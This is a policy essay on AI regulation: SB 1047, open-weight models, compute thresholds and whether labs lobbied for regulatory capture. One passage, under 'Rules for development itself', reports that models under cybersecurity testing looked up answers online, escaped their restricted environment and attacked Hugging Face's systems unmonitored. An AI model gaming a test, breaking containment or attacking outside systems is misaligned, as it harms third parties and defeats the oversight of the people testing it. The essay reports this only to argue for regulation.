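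A commenter on Aaronson's blog disagreed, arguing that a big company could use the law against a smaller rival, which would spend a fortune on lawyers and expert witnesses to prove that its model wasn't covered. This might be a problem for a company spending $90 million on training, but it is hard to see how it threatens one spending $1 million.

The defenders have the stronger argument on direct costs but do less well on indirect ones. Timothy Lee, a journalist with a computer science degree, thought, like Howard, that the bill could discourage companies from publishing large models. He noted in Understanding AI's *A California bill could seriously limit open-weight AI models* that Meta's largest Llama model at the time fell below the compute threshold, but the next one might not. Meta's lawyers might then advise keeping the weights private because the company would be responsible for versions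 that strangers had modified. Lee foresaw a market with strong closed models and much weaker open ones.

Mowshowitz replied that the final bill was narrower than this. A developer would be liable only if its failure to take reasonable care caused or materially enabled the harm, and harm from information that an ordinary person could easily find elsewhere would not count. He thought Meta shouldn't release a model if it couldn't do so without being negligent, and had told Lee, "If SB 1047 stops them, that's a sign that they should have been stopped."

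This is a respectable answer, but anyone who gives it can no longer claim that the bill would leave small developers alone. On this view, those developers would have to do without certain models for everyone's safety, so the strength of the answer depends on how dangerous those models are.

### The case against releasing every model

Developers lose control of a model's weights once they publish them, which is also the main safety argument against releasing every model. Bengio gave the example of an open model that people were using on a massive scale to generate child pornography. The developer's terms forbade this but made no difference, and Bengio said "we can never go back".

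Aaronson offered a more extreme case to readers who objected to the rule on modified models. In it, a developer finds that its model could help almost anyone engineer a pandemic, trains the model to refuse, and publishes the weights. A second person removes the refusals with a day's computing, and a third uses the result to kill ten million people. Aaronson considered both the developer and the person who removed the refusals guilty of something like reckless endangerment. If fear of liability kept the developer from publishing, he considered that "not an unintended byproduct but the intended effect".

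Few people would defend publication in that case, but most models are nothing like it. Lee compared them to trucks. No manufacturer could certify that a terrorist would never fill one with explosives, but it would be crazy to ban trucks. A model that helps attackers break into computers may help defenders even more, and Lee doubted that a court would let Meta count those benefits in its favour. Another of Aaronson's readers, Nick Moran, objected that the bill also made developers plan for combinations of their model with other software, including software that did not yet exist. He couldn't see how anyone could test for that.

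Defenders of open models also argue that openness makes AI safer, because outsiders can examine a model without the developer's permission. Some of their critics grant part of this. David Atkinson, a former in-house lawyer at the Allen Institute for AI, which publishes open models, opposes special exemptions for them. But *Open Shouldn't Mean Exempt* (Atkinson, 2025) acknowledges that open models let researchers reproduce results and study a model's inner workings. He would protect non-commercial research from liability under a narrow safe harbour with strict conditions, and hold everyone else to the standards that apply to closed models. He also denies that open models have done much to break up the oligopoly, though that is one of the main arguments for them.

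Atkinson's principle is easiest to apply to copyright and privacy, where a developer can break the law in the same way whether or not it publishes the weights. It is harder to apply to safety, because if every developer had the same duty to monitor users, only closed developers could meet it. SB 1047's shutdown rule, as amended, avoided this kind of problem.

The argument that publishing models lets outsiders find their flaws also has a limit. When someone finds a flaw in ordinary open-source software, users install the fix, but a criminal who has downloaded a dangerous model wants the flaw and can keep the old copy. Outside scrutiny is therefore a good reason to publish a model whose worst uses are tolerable, but a poor reason to publish one that could help start a pandemic. For models in between, a regulator would need evidence of what they add to the tools criminals already have.

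### *Frontier AI Regulation*

The best-developed early proposal for dealing with such models came from a group that included both lab employees and independent researchers. Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues (2023), in *Frontier AI Regulation*, identified three problems:

- Dangerous abilities can appear unexpectedly, even after release.
- Developers cannot reliably stop people from misusing a model.
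- Models spread quickly, through publication, theft or imitation.

The third problem is the most relevant to open weights. Training a leading model cost tens of millions of dollars at the time, but running one is far cheaper, so many more people can misuse such a model than can build it.

They called open-sourcing "an important public good" but suggested holding back the most dangerous models until developers could release them safely, much as security researchers keep a software flaw secret until a fix is available.

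Their scheme had three parts. Experts, academics and consumer representatives would help write safety standards. Developers would register with the government and report to it, so that regulators knew what was being developed. To make companies comply, governments could start with voluntary certification, then give a regulator power to punish violations, and finally require licences to release a frontier model or even to train one. The authors thought licences were justified only for the highest-risk activities and were probably excessive for the models of 2023. They wanted subsidies to help smaller organisations comply.

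Critics can point out that three of the six lead authors worked at OpenAI or Google DeepMind, and that a Microsoft scientist was among the other eighteen authors. Defenders can reply that the rest came mainly from universities, think tanks and research centres, and that being listed did not mean endorsing every claim. Jeremy Howard, who later attacked SB 1047, is among those thanked for their comments.

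Both sides can also cite the text. Anderljung and colleagues warned that licensing could concentrate power in the licensed companies, and that a regulator without its own expertise was open to capture. They suggested independent experts, a broad range of interest groups in rulemaking and a waiting period before officials could work for companies they had regulated. These would be strange warnings to publish if the aim were to conceal a plan for capture. But a legislature could adopt the licences without the precautions. An appendix also raises the possibility of minimal requirements for open-sourcing models trained with a tenth or a hundredth of the threshold compute, because someone else might train them further. Such a rule would cover models well below the frontier, and it would apply only to developers who publish their weights.

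### Rules for development itself

The debate over open weights concerns what happens after a model is released, but in the summer of 2026 closed models caused damage before their release. Models that OpenAI was testing on a set of cybersecurity problems looked for the answers online, broke out of their restricted environment, and attacked Hugging Face's systems. Nobody was monitoring them. *It's Time to Regulate the AI Development Process* (MacCarthy and Beier, 2026) reports that other companies' experiments also went wrong, and that the targets included government websites in Australia and the United States.

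They argue that the law should therefore govern research and testing as well as products. Better containment might have prevented the attack on Hugging Face, but they doubt that any containment will hold a sufficiently capable model. The companies can't be expected to slow down on their own, because each fears that a rival will take a decisive lead. This also suggests a less sinister reason for a lab to ask for regulation, which is that it may want to be more careful but can't do so without falling behind unless its competitors must be careful too.

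The incidents count against the view that closed models are the safe option. OpenAI had kept the weights to itself, and the victim was a company best known for hosting open ones. The incidents also support a duty to contain and monitor dangerous experiments, which is much harder to describe as an attack on open source. The duty would fall first on the labs that run such experiments. Developers who intended to publish their weights could comply as well as anyone else, because they still have the only copy during training. The cost could still exclude newcomers if the same protocols applied to a university testing a small model, so the law's requirements would have to depend on how dangerous the experiment was. The law would also do nothing about a dangerous model once someone had published it.

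## Whom the rules reached and what the companies lobbied for

Nobody can know Altman's motives for certain, but parts of this dispute do not depend on them. The size of a training run can be calculated, many of the companies' letters to legislators are public, and anyone can check whether businesses still use open models.

### Which models the thresholds covered

A common rule of thumb for estimating the compute needed to train a language model is to multiply its number of parameters by the number of tokens it trains on, then by six. (Tokens are the words and pieces of words that software splits text into.) For each token, the model performs about one multiplication and one addition per parameter to make a prediction. Working out how the parameters should change takes about four more operations per parameter, for a total of six. This estimate leaves out some smaller computations, but it is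 accurate enough to compare a model with a legal threshold.

A model with 7 billion parameters, small enough to run on a good home computer, might train on 2 trillion tokens:

6 × (7 × 10^9) × (2 × 10^12) = 8.4 × 10^22 FLOP

Llama 3.1 405B, the largest open-weight model Meta had released when California was debating SB 1047, has 405 billion parameters. Meta trained it on about 15.6 trillion tokens:

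6 × (4.05 × 10^11) × (1.56 × 10^13) ≈ 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP

The table compares both with the thresholds, and adds a small model trained on much more text.

| Model | Training compute (FLOP) | Share of the EU's 10^25 | Share of the 10^26 in the executive order and SB 1047 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion parameters, 2 trillion tokens | 8.4 × 10^22 | 0.8% | 0.08% |
| 7 billion parameters, 15 trillion tokens | 6.3 × 10^23 | 6% | 0.6% |
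| Llama 3.1 405B | 3.8 × 10^25 | 380% | 38% |

The small models are far below the thresholds for the heavy duties, but the one trained on more text passes 10^23 FLOP, the level at which the European Commission treats a model as general-purpose. Its developer would therefore need a copyright policy and a training summary. The EU presumes that Llama 3.1 405B poses systemic risk, but SB 1047 would not have covered it.

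People who adapt existing models were even further from the threshold. Fine-tuning all of Llama 3.1 405B on 100 million tokens takes about 2.4 × 10^20 operations, or 1/156,000 of what Meta used to train it. Reaching the EU's one-third threshold would take about 5.2 trillion tokens.

So the bill's defenders were right that it would directly cover only very large companies, at least at 2024 prices. But training gets cheaper. Suppose a chip does 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second and rents for $2 an hour. It does 1.44 × 10^18 operations in an hour, so a run of 10^26 operations costs about $139 million. If the rent falls to $1, the run costs about $69 million. A company spending $70 million on a run would then have come under the executive order's reporting rule without having grown. The EU's threshold is ten times lower, so the same fall in rent would cut the cost of reaching it from about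 $14 million to $7 million, which many startups can raise.

SB 1047's cost test would have changed this, because the law would have covered only models that met both the compute and cost tests. At $1 an hour per chip, a run would have had to reach about 1.44 × 10^26 operations before it cost $100 million. Cheaper chips would therefore have raised the effective threshold and kept smaller companies out of the law. But a dangerous model could also have become cheap enough to escape the law. Better training methods cause a similar problem under either test, since developers need less compute to reach the same ability. A regulator who lowered a compute threshold to catch such models would reach smaller developers too, unless the law also had a cost test.

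In July 2024, Nathan Lambert wrote in Interconnects' *SB 1047, AI regulation, and unlikely allies for open models* that the combined test was "much more reasonable" than compute alone, but he still disliked thresholds. He argued that training compute is hard to measure because data centers run well below their theoretical capacity, and that developers could avoid a limit by spending more on running a model than on training it, or by linking several specialised models together. Of the two usual complaints, he considered small developers' compliance costs the simpler and liability for other people's modifications the one with more impact. The arithmetic above supports him, since it answers most of the complaint about compliance costs but cannot show whether Meta's lawyers would have let the company publish its next model.

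### Strict rules or weak ones

Through 2025, the largest AI companies mostly lobbied against enforceable rules when governments proposed them. A company that wanted to shut out competitors would be expected to lobby for strict rules.

OpenAI's lobbying in Europe is the earliest example. TIME reported in June 2023, a month after Altman asked the Senate for licences, that OpenAI had lobbied to weaken the AI Act. In a paper sent to EU officials in 2022, the company had argued that GPT-3 was not in itself a high-risk system. This supports the charge that the labs wanted leniency, but gives little support to the theory that they wanted to exclude anyone, since a high-risk label for general-purpose systems would have burdened smaller developers too.

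The companies split over SB 1047, but none of the four largest developers asked for it to be tougher. Google and Meta sent Senator Wiener letters of concern, ThePrint reported, and Meta warned that the bill would make California a worse place to develop AI. OpenAI (2024) opposed it on 21 August and said it supported federal regulation. Wiener replied that the company "doesn't criticise a single provision of the bill", according to Silicon Republic's *OpenAI says California AI safety bill will slow innovation* (2024). Because the state bill was about to pass and no federal law existed, OpenAI's position was in practice a preference for no law. Meta's position is also consistent with wanting lenient rules, though Meta was also protecting its freedom to publish weights.

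In July 2024, Anthropic offered to support the bill if legislators changed it. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #40* lists the main requests: far fewer penalties before any harm had occurred, no criminal penalties, no duty on cloud companies to check the identity of big customers, and no Frontier Model Division. The last request fits poorly with the theory of exclusion. Andrew Ng had warned that large companies would capture the division and use it against open source, but Anthropic, itself a large company, asked legislators to drop it.

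Another passage in the same letter fits exclusion better. Anthropic described its own safety policy as "a reasonable burden" for any company able to spend $100 million on training a model. If a firm's existing practices become law, it has to change little, while its rivals have to catch up. But these rivals could afford a $100 million training run, and several had already promised to publish similar policies. After the August amendments, Anthropic (2024) told Governor Newsom that the bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs", but said it was not certain.

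OpenAI moved further from licensing in 2025. In March it asked the White House to shield AI companies from state laws in return for voluntary cooperation with federal testing. In May Altman told the Senate Commerce Committee that requiring companies to get government approval before releasing powerful models would badly damage America's lead. Two years earlier he had proposed a licensing agency to another Senate committee. Chinese competition or the new administration may have changed his mind. Both of the 2025 positions would have lightened the rules for startups as well as OpenAI, which is evidence that the company wanted lenient rules and was not trying to exclude competitors.

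That summer OpenAI also lobbied against SB 53, SB 1047's successor. It told Newsom that large firms could absorb compliance costs but "early-stage teams often cannot", much as Altman had told the Senate in 2023. Newsom signed the bill in September 2025. The law requires AI companies with annual revenue of at least $500 million to publish a framework describing how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks and protect their models from theft. Companies must generally report serious incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger.

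A year later OpenAI asked California to make SB 53 stricter. Quiroz-Gutierrez reported in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (2026) that the company, in a post on 21 August 2026, proposed requiring developers to monitor models during training and testing, with stronger cybersecurity throughout. OpenAI's models had attacked Hugging Face the month before. The company said its own new safeguards had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". Darren Kimura, who runs the AI control company AI Squared, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that such requirements could create a "moat" by raising costs for smaller developers, but might also be necessary.

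This is probably the best evidence for exclusion in OpenAI's record. The company had already paid for the safeguards it wanted the law to require, and a year earlier it had explained why smaller firms would struggle with such costs. Yet the existing framework duty applies only above $500 million in revenue, so the proposal would threaten a startup with $20 million only if legislators set a lower threshold for the new duties. OpenAI's intentions would be easier to trust if it had asked California to keep the $500 million threshold for those duties.

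Both sides could also cite the labs' treatment of open-weight models in July 2026. Axios reported that OpenAI and Anthropic had been warning officials in Washington about powerful open models. In their letter of 24 July, Microsoft and its 24 co-signatories asked the government to expand access to computing power and avoid "premature restrictions" on open models. After OpenAI and Google signed that weekend, Anthropic was the only frontier lab that had declined, according to Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026).

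The signatures are some evidence against exclusion, but OpenAI and Google gave up very little by signing. Both sell closed models and promised nothing in the letter about their own weights. An OpenAI spokesperson had also said shortly before that open models belonged within a national framework, without explaining how that framework would treat them.

Amodei replied in a post for Anthropic on 27 July. He wrote that banning American firms from using Chinese open models would protect companies like his from competition, but that this had never been his goal and that a ban would not stop criminals. He asked for three other measures: tighter controls on selling chips to China, action against industrial-scale distillation, and mandatory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed. Less capable models from startups and universities would be exempt. He also doubted the signatories'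 view that openness favours defenders, and gave biology as a counterexample, because an attacker might quickly turn a virus into a weapon while a vaccine takes years.

Anthropic rejected the measure that would have protected it most directly, which counts against the view that it simply wanted to shut out competitors. But the chip controls and the action against distillation would both slow its Chinese competitors. The tests could also exclude open models if regulators required safeguards that nobody could remove. Amodei wrote that testing should decide whether open models are riskier, so the effect on those models depends largely on what the tests measure and who designs them.

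Anthropic has asked for enforceable rules more consistently than OpenAI. In Massachusetts it endorsed a bill that required independent tests every six months and let the state attorney general sue companies that did not comply. Axios reported that OpenAI later endorsed a version without those provisions. If strict rules protect established companies from competitors, as the regulatory capture argument holds, OpenAI passed up that protection.

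### What experts said about industry influence

Companies do much of their lobbying in private, and letters and testimony don't reveal it. For *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (2024), Wei, Ezell and colleagues therefore asked people who work on AI policy what they had seen. They held 17 interviews of 40 to 60 minutes in January and February 2024. The interviewees included current and former congressional staff, academics, and people at think tanks and advocacy groups in the United States, Britain and the EU. The researchers invited nobody who then worked for a developer of general-purpose models. Two of them independently sorted the anonymised transcripts by theme.

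They counted how many interviews identified each channel of influence as important:

- Agenda-setting, which means steering what policymakers discuss, came up in 15 interviews.
- Advocacy, such as private meetings and dinners, came up in 13.
- Influence through academia, for instance by funding research, came up in 10.
- Information management, usually withholding facts about models, came up in 9.
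- The prestige of technical experts and executives came up in 7, as did influence through the media.

Most interviewees feared that industry influence would lead to weak regulation or none. Only three discussed companies using policy to affect competition, and two of those doubted that it was happening. One said the developers' products were not yet commercially successful, so the developers had no reason to build moats. The other thought barriers to entry were irrelevant when a training run could cost a billion dollars. The first reason no longer holds, given what Anthropic now earns. The second still has some force for companies that train frontier models, but it does not apply to people who build on models others have published.

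A former congressional staffer described something closer to exclusion, suggesting that large companies might want the law to adopt their existing practices so that they avoid new costs while competitors have to operate "at that level". OpenAI's proposal for SB 53 fits this description quite well.

Wei and colleagues also complicate the idea that open-source exemptions guard against capture, since companies can use arguments for openness, as well as safety, to protect their business. An interviewee cited efforts to weaken the EU AI Act by defining its open-source exemption broadly and raising its compute thresholds. Two others independently mentioned Mistral, a French company that publishes open-weight models. Its co-founder Cédric O, a former senior French official, lobbied for a provision that would have exempted the company.

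These counts show which channels worried a small group of experts before the fight over SB 1047. They do not measure how often companies used a channel or whether it worked. Leaving out the developers' staff probably made the sample more suspicious of industry. Even so, most interviewees did not believe that companies had already captured American AI policy. Wei and colleagues count influence as capture only if it produces a policy against the public interest, so the lobbying record shows at most attempts at capture, and trying to defeat a bad bill would not count as an attempt.

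In *Anti-Regulatory AI* (2025), Rui-Jie Yew and Brian Judge argue that companies can use evaluations, alignment techniques and even open-source releases to direct regulators toward voluntary standards that the industry controls. On this account, talk of safety helps companies avoid oversight, whereas the suspicion on r/LocalLLaMA is that it helps them bring in onerous rules. OpenAI's 2025 offer of voluntary testing in return for relief from state laws is a good example of what Yew and Judge describe. But voluntary practices can also become binding. Several labs published safety frameworks by choice before SB 53 made such frameworks compulsory for the largest companies.

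### Whether open models disappeared

Companies kept releasing open models. Moonshot published the full weights of Kimi K3 on 27 July 2026, a day early, according to the Jamestown Foundation's *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open Weight Models*. In September the US standards agency NIST identified a newer model from another Chinese company, Zhipu, as the most capable open-weight model so far at cyberattacks. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026), in a report written with the House select committee on the Chinese Communist Party, describes this finding and the spread of Chinese models through American business.

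During a seven-month investigation, the two committees obtained documents from Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor. IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026) reports that Airbnb runs customised versions of Alibaba's Qwen models on servers in the United States. Chinese models help it handle about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts, and one writes summaries of roughly 250,000 support cases and calls. DoorDash had deployed 25 families of Chinese models that each cost at least $5,000 to run. Neither company had paid the Chinese developers anything, so sales figures would leave out nearly all of this use.

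The committees found that companies chose Chinese open models because they were cheap, easy to customise and nearly as good as the best American ones. They concluded in November that the United States had no open-weight alternative that could compete on both price and performance. The evidence on why firms chose these models covers only three companies, and the committees' chairmen, both Republicans, want to reduce dependence on Chinese models. It is still useful because it comes from the firms themselves and runs against the chairmen's aim.

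They mainly recommend a national effort to build American open models and a ban on Chinese ones in federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, as Smalley reported in *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (2026). The ban would remove some competition for American closed models, while the national effort would create more.

Open models never faced the rules that critics feared, so their survival does not show that the warnings were wrong. Altman's proposed licences and SB 1047 never took effect, the executive order did not restrict open weights, and Europe softened its duties for open developers. Some of the softening followed complaints from Hugging Face, EleutherAI and others, so the critics may have helped to prevent the outcome they predicted.

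The same gap in the evidence weakens the critics' case. Lambert warned in 2024 that anything slowing American open-source AI would "heavily favor China". By November 2026 Chinese developers led the market for open models, but SB 1047 had never taken effect, so its duties cannot explain why American companies fell behind. Fear of future laws might have contributed. The House Homeland Security Committee offers other explanations, including Chinese state support, subsidised computing power, and the use of fraudulent accounts to copy the abilities of American models.

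Chinese restrictions, as well as American rules, could limit the supply. Some newer Chinese licences require large commercial users to negotiate separate terms, and Beijing has reportedly considered limiting foreign access to China's most advanced models. Airbnb can keep running the weights it already has but has no guarantee of getting the next version.

Europe may eventually provide a better test, since its duties for the largest open models are now enforceable. Researchers could check whether developers start withholding models trained with more than 10^25 operations from European users while continuing to release smaller ones. Four months of enforcement is too short to tell.
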